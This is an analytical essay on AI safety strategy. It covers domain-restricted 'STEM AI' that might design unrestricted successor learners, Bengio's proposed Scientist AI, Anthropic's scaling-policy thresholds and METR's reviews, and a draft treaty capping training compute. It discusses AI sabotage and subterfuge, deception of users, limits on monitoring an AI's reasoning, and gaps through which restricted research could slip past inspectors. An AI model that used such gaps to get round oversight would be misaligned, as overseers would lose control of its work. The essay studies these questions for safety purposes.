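Hubinger compared 11 proposals and thought that only STEM AI could not help with alignment, because that work involves thinking about people. A STEM AI could reduce its successors' prediction errors, but it could not tell whether their advice was honest or just what people like to hear. It could therefore make them much more capable without detecting that they had become less trustworthy.

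Hubinger feared that this asymmetry would lead to what Bostrom called a "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes a catastrophe so easy to cause that ordinary government and policing probably could not prevent one. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few malicious people could destroy many cities. In Hubinger's version, the dangerous technology is whatever makes advanced AI easy to build. Many more groups could then build advanced AI with no better idea of how to align it, and could accidentally cause a disaster.

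The asymmetry is only partial, because some safety research is mathematics. A STEM AI could improve the proof tools that Dalrymple's gatekeeper needs. If its builders let it study neural networks, it might also find better ways to trace how a network reaches an answer. But it could not recognise that one part of the network represented an auditor's opinions, so people or another AI would have to interpret what it found.

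Hubinger's suggested remedy, whole-brain emulation, might let researchers run as software and work on alignment much faster. However, an emulated brain contains about as complete a model of a person as possible. The remedy would therefore produce a successor without the original restriction, although that successor would start with a particular person's values.

### Who runs the designs, and what they add

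One reply to the successor argument is that a design does nothing until somebody runs it, and people can decline to run it. This reply works best when operators have asked for an AI design, because they know what they have received. It works less well when they asked for something else and the system's answer includes a general learner. The engineer in the protein example decides only to try a good program on different data, not to release an unrestricted AI.

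Competition also makes it less useful to refuse a successor design. Anthropic once promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it changed this commitment because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Similarly, a laboratory that refused to use an efficient new learner would prevent little if a rival had a copy.

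A second reply is that a restricted designer adds little danger where unrestricted AI already does AI research, as it now does at leading laboratories. A STEM AI that found the same improvements a few months later would make almost no difference.

The reply fails if the restricted designer is much better at AI research than the unrestricted systems, which builders might allow because they think the restriction makes greater ability safe. It also fails if governments stop unrestricted AI research, because a STEM AI might then be the best AI researcher still running. While ordinary AI development continues, a restricted system adds little danger but also does little to prevent danger from other systems. If ordinary development stopped, the restricted system could be very valuable, but its designs would matter far more.

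A third reply is that the restriction only has to work for a limited time. Arbital suggests that an AI with a good understanding of matter and technology could still bring about a "pivotal achievement", an event that greatly improves humanity's prospects. Hubinger similarly thought that a STEM AI's inventions might give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could challenge them. The owners could then invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. Successors would be a problem only if they appeared before the owners had secured this lead, so the owners would have to keep any useful learning methods secret until then.

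Critics doubt that a system ignorant of people could help much with such a plan. The plan's success would depend on how governments, companies and the public reacted, which the system could not predict. People would have to do the planning themselves and use the AI only to supply technology. It is hard to see how a small group could turn even a remarkable invention into lasting influence over AI development, unless it already had great power or was willing to do enormous harm. If the group succeeded, it would still have to solve the alignment problem, and the STEM AI could not help directly with that.

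Some defenders of domain restriction accept most of this. For their plan to work, an AI must be able to do excellent science without models of people, such an AI must be safer than the alternatives, and science alone must be enough to change the outcome. They think this combination is unlikely, but likely enough to study, especially since few researchers have worked on it.

### Doubts about usefulness and oversight

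Other objections would apply even if a restricted system never designed anything. In a comment on Arbital's page about the behaviorist genie, Paul Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would require both an extremely well-coordinated group or world and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI. He therefore suggested leaving the idea until researchers had run out of more urgent ones.

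Information theory gives one way to measure the lost usefulness. Suppose there are 1,024 possible layouts for a city's transit system. Choosing the one that suits the residents best takes ten bits of information about what they want, or ten yes-or-no answers. If the operators' specification of costs and travel times provides six bits, 16 layouts remain. An AI that understands the residents might work out the other four bits, but one that knows nothing about them can only guess. The loss is smaller in physics and mathematics, where operators can often specify exactly what they want.

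A restricted system may also be harder to supervise. People can judge an AI by its results alone or also by its reasoning, for example by rewarding reasoning they can follow. Feedback on reasoning teaches the system something about the people who give it, so builders who want to keep the system ignorant may have to rely on results, such as whether a proof is valid. The system would then have to find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, and might settle on one that nobody understands.

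Defenders of domain restriction answer that it is easier to detect what a system is thinking about than what it intends. After years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is trying to help those people or manipulate them. If so, overseers would do better to forbid all thinking about people than to look for bad intentions. Critics are more optimistic about supervising systems that understand people, and they expect such systems to be far more useful. The two sides disagree largely about how well people will learn to inspect an AI's reasoning.

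Successor design is a problem for both sides, because the protein program would pass even a check that perfectly detected thinking about people. Forbidding reasoning about agents in general, as some on both sides think a domain restriction should, would not rule out successor design either, because a sequence learner is not an agent and a system can design one without thinking about agents. If the system's reasoning is also hard to follow, its overseers may not understand why it chose a general design over a narrow one.

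### Keeping knowledge of people and dropping goals

Developers could instead let an AI learn about people but avoid giving it goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model develops theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Training would teach the system to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it. To forecast an election, it could estimate the probability of each result in an imagined world where its forecast does not influence voters. This would remove any incentive to choose a self-fulfilling forecast.

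Bengio and colleagues propose using this system to help researchers build smarter AI systems, including superintelligent ones, more safely. They consider it particularly dangerous to use agents for this task. They also propose using the system to speed up science and to check the actions of AI agents.

A Scientist AI would largely avoid Hubinger's asymmetry. Researchers could ask it how likely a new training method is to produce a system that deceives its users, a question that a STEM AI could not understand. But a successor designed by a Scientist AI could have goals even though its designer has none, just as a STEM AI's successor could have knowledge that the STEM AI lacks.

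Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and reporting what happened. This would take less effort than misusing the protein program, because the system would already know about people and would need no further training. They would rely on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this misuse.

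A commenter on the proposal also doubted that there is a sharp line between agents and other systems, since a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone treats its top-rated move as its choice. The commenter added that several theories might fit the same data, and that people could not monitor how a superintelligent system chose among them. In AI design, for example, two theories might explain every past experiment equally well but make different predictions about whether a new system is safe. Another commenter defended the approach more modestly, arguing that a system is less likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards its answers directly than if it rewards their long-term effects.

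### How company thresholds would apply

Some AI companies set ability thresholds at which they plan to take extra precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. A powerful STEM AI might meet this threshold because of its physics ability alone, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research ability.

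Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A STEM AI could not do this, because much of the researchers' work involves understanding colleagues and judging human language.

Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automated research must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

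This test does not depend on what an AI knows about people, so training methods from a STEM AI could count towards it, but they would need to have a very large effect. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If a STEM AI made algorithms five times as efficient on top of a normal year's progress, the combined gain would be 9 × 5 = 45, or about 1.7 years of normal progress. This falls short of doubling the pace of progress, and a single discovery would not necessarily lead to faster progress later.

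Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns sabotage by misaligned AI, including AI that manipulates how a company trains its successors. This threshold covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. A STEM AI would probably be poor at subterfuge, so it might fall below the threshold even if it designed the company's next model.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a financial filing on 10 November, the company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

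METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers progress faster.

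At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test more systematically how its models tend to behave. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes the company's commitment at this point as pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

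The company could learn from the logs that a training method came from a STEM AI, which would help it decide how to handle the method. But the industry recommendations on theft concern model weights, which are large files that a company can guard. An employee could memorise a training method as short as Lion's three lines of algebra.

### How a treaty would apply

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would also restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. People could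 keep using existing AI systems.

Scher and colleagues included research because limits on computing would not be enough. They cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size could come with little warning.

The draft allows and encourages AI research for particular applications, such as drug discovery and materials science, so a STEM AI's ordinary work would be legal. A much better method of training general-purpose AI would be restricted research, which the treaty's officials would classify as either controlled or prohibited. Each country would also have to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental restricted discoveries. The chemists would have to report the protein program, but only if they realised how general it was.

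If they didn't, the engineer might still run into the training rules. Inspectors would check that supervised training runs used only approved methods, so they should notice an unfamiliar learner. But runs of less than 10²² operations would need no approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most anyone could connect outside a monitored facility, could do that many in about a week. A sufficiently efficient learner might become dangerous within this limit.

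The treaty might also prevent anyone from training a powerful STEM AI, because its limit on training applies regardless of subject. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. A STEM AI that already existed when the treaty began would be harder to deal with because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research.

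In 2025 they thought that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They also warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would need more invasive controls on how people used it. Anthropic's announcement suggests that this point is close, if not already here. Inspectors could not tell from the requests alone whether a STEM AI's work was legal. A request for a protein predictor is permitted research, but the AI might answer it with a training method that the treaty would restrict.
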